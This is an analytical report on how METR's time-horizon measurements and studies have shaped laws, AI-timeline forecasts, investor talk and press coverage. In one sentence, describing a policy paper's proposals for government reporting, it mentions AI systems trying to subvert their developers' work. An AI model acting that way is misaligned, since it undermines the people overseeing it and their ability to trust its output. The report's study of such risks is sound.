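CAISI, the American counterpart to AISI, is part of the standards agency NIST, and METR belongs to a NIST consortium. NIST's web page listing CAISI's work includes tests of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, and a joint exercise with AISI, but doesn't mention METR. It also includes a draft guide to evaluating the "uplift" that AI provides, open for comment until February 2027. Uplift usually means how much AI improves what people can do. METR has also studied this, but that doesn't show that NIST got the idea from METR.

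### Laws and codes

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators, and New York's RAISE Act also requires published safety plans. These rules support METR's kind of work but don't use its measurements. The EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all use the computing power spent on training to help determine which models or developers they cover, and none uses a time horizon.

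METR has a better claim to have influenced these laws through its earlier work on companies' safety policies. California now requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Several companies already had such plans, based on an idea that METR helped introduce in 2023, and the law made part of that practice compulsory. But the companies' own policies and their promises at the Seoul summit came between METR's work and the law, so METR's share of the credit is hard to judge.

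Some policy researchers want governments to collect the kind of evidence METR has to negotiate for. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends confidential reporting systems through which companies would disclose, for example, how they divide their computing power and how often AI systems try to subvert their work. Anthropic withdrew from METR's check on how it divides its computing power. The paper also cites METR's 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, which was current when the paper was written in March. It offers advice to governments but does not show that any government has followed it.

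### How the AI Futures Project uses time horizons

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had almost finished the scenario when METR published its chart in March 2025, but has since relied on METR a good deal. According to Witkin, the group called METR's work "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

The group's later model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), forecasts several milestones, including the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model tracks "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

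To predict when an Automated Coder would arrive, the forecasters had to estimate how much effective compute it would need. They chose the METR time horizon they thought it would have, then extended the trend of rising time horizons with effective compute until it reached that level.

The weak step is choosing the horizon an Automated Coder would need. Suppose the best model has a 12-hour horizon that doubles every four months. An Automated Coder would then arrive in about 15 months if it needs a horizon of one working month, or about 30 months if it needs a working year of 2,000 hours. METR's data can't show which is right, because that depends on how well success on METR's tasks carries over to an entire job.

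Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". They say it's unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that people disagree strongly about whether each doubling will take less effective compute than the last.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount, partly because of METR's revised time horizons.

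In August the group added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes software engineers. They prefer the uplift method. In a simple version, Kokotajlo assumes that AI now makes engineers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

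The date this method gives depends less on its starting point than on the assumed doubling time. If AI now makes engineers only 1.5 times as fast, the gain is half as large and the date is just one doubling, or five months, later. The doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, citing METR's follow-up study of programmers. That matches the time saving among the study's new participants, but their results were also compatible with a slowdown. METR thought the study probably understated the benefit, so Kokotajlo's reading is defensible, though he states it more firmly than the data support.

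All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging, but their own medians still differed. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance of a date after October 2070.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The group changed its forecasts much more in November, and Lifland and colleagues say "the single biggest source" of this change was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

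The estimate challenged an important assumption in the forecasters' model. In December 2025 the model had given later dates than *AI 2027*, largely because they assumed that AI would speed up research less before automation was complete. The forecasters took METR's study to mean that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

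They then produced new dates in several ways, some of which depend on METR's study much more than others:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Depends on METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 | Yes |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 | Partly |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 | No |
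| Extend the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 | No |

Without METR's estimate, the forecast would probably have been somewhat later, but 2027 would still have been a serious possibility. The February date also depends on when the speed-up happens. The date moved later when the forecasters added a requirement that the speed-up be only 1.2 in May 2026.

The forecasters largely accepted METR's central figures, but METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.24 times as fast. That is close to the figure the forecasters used for May, so there would be much less reason for such a large change. The group published its new forecast within five days of METR's study and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the main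 conclusions.

Mowshowitz writes that the study moved many people towards earlier dates. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the study shifted his view strongly on how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately on whether an intelligence explosion will follow. He is right to separate the two, because AI could take over the research without progress running away if each further improvement were harder to find. An intelligence explosion requires feedback strong enough to keep progress accelerating even if computing power stays fixed.

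Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) also cites METR's time horizons among the reasons for an earlier change of mind. They doubled about every three and a half months in 2025 and jumped in early 2026, though the post calls the measurement of that jump unreliable. Its other reasons include a run of models that beat expectations and demonstrations of agents completing very large projects.

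METR has changed forecasts, but the forecasters have close ties to it. The AI Futures Project has its office one floor above METR's in Berkeley. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, a METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Cotra also thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post about the Anthropic study. Agreement between METR's staff and these forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had never met.

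### Investors, executives and the press

The strongest claims about investors come from an April 2026 New York Times profile of METR, reprinted in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?*. The profile calls METR's chart an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and suggests it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is "holding up the global stock market". It also says chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments.

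The article quotes Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, who says METR's evaluations have been "hugely influential" well beyond Silicon Valley. But neither the article nor TIME's profile names an investor who bought or sold anything because of METR's chart, or a chief executive who changed a plan because of it. Witkin mentions businesspeople posting the chart online, but on its importance he quotes an engineer, Zhengdong Wang of Google DeepMind, who wrote that many people first came across the argument for AI's importance through the chart. His comment is good evidence that the chart is well known, but it doesn't show whether executives or investors read it correctly.

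*AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report carried by the local radio station Coast FM, also says that markets move on small changes in AI assessments, but it gives no example. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because a model is often already on sale when METR publishes its time horizon. A change in share prices could therefore be a reaction to the model itself.

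METR's correction of 3 March 2026 would be a cleaner test of whether investors follow the chart closely, because it cut the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about 17% although the model hadn't changed. If investors do follow it closely, some share prices should have moved. The New York Times profile, published six weeks later, mentions no such reaction.

Press coverage has made METR better known, but it doesn't always describe METR's findings accurately. The New York Times article describes the horizon as the length of task an agent can complete "reliably", when METR's main figure is for tasks the agent fails half the time. The article also says METR's follow-up study found that AI tools sped programmers up by about 20%. That is close to the result for the few programmers who returned from the first trial, but the much larger group of new participants saved far less time.

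Sky News opens by saying that AI gets "twice as good" every seven months, which isn't what METR measures either. It then explains the 50% success rate clearly and quotes METR's Joel Becker, who says he and his colleagues are "increasingly nervous" about their measurements. Becker also said he had stopped paying into a pension since understanding the trend in AI. That is the only specific financial decision in either article, and it was made by someone who works at METR.
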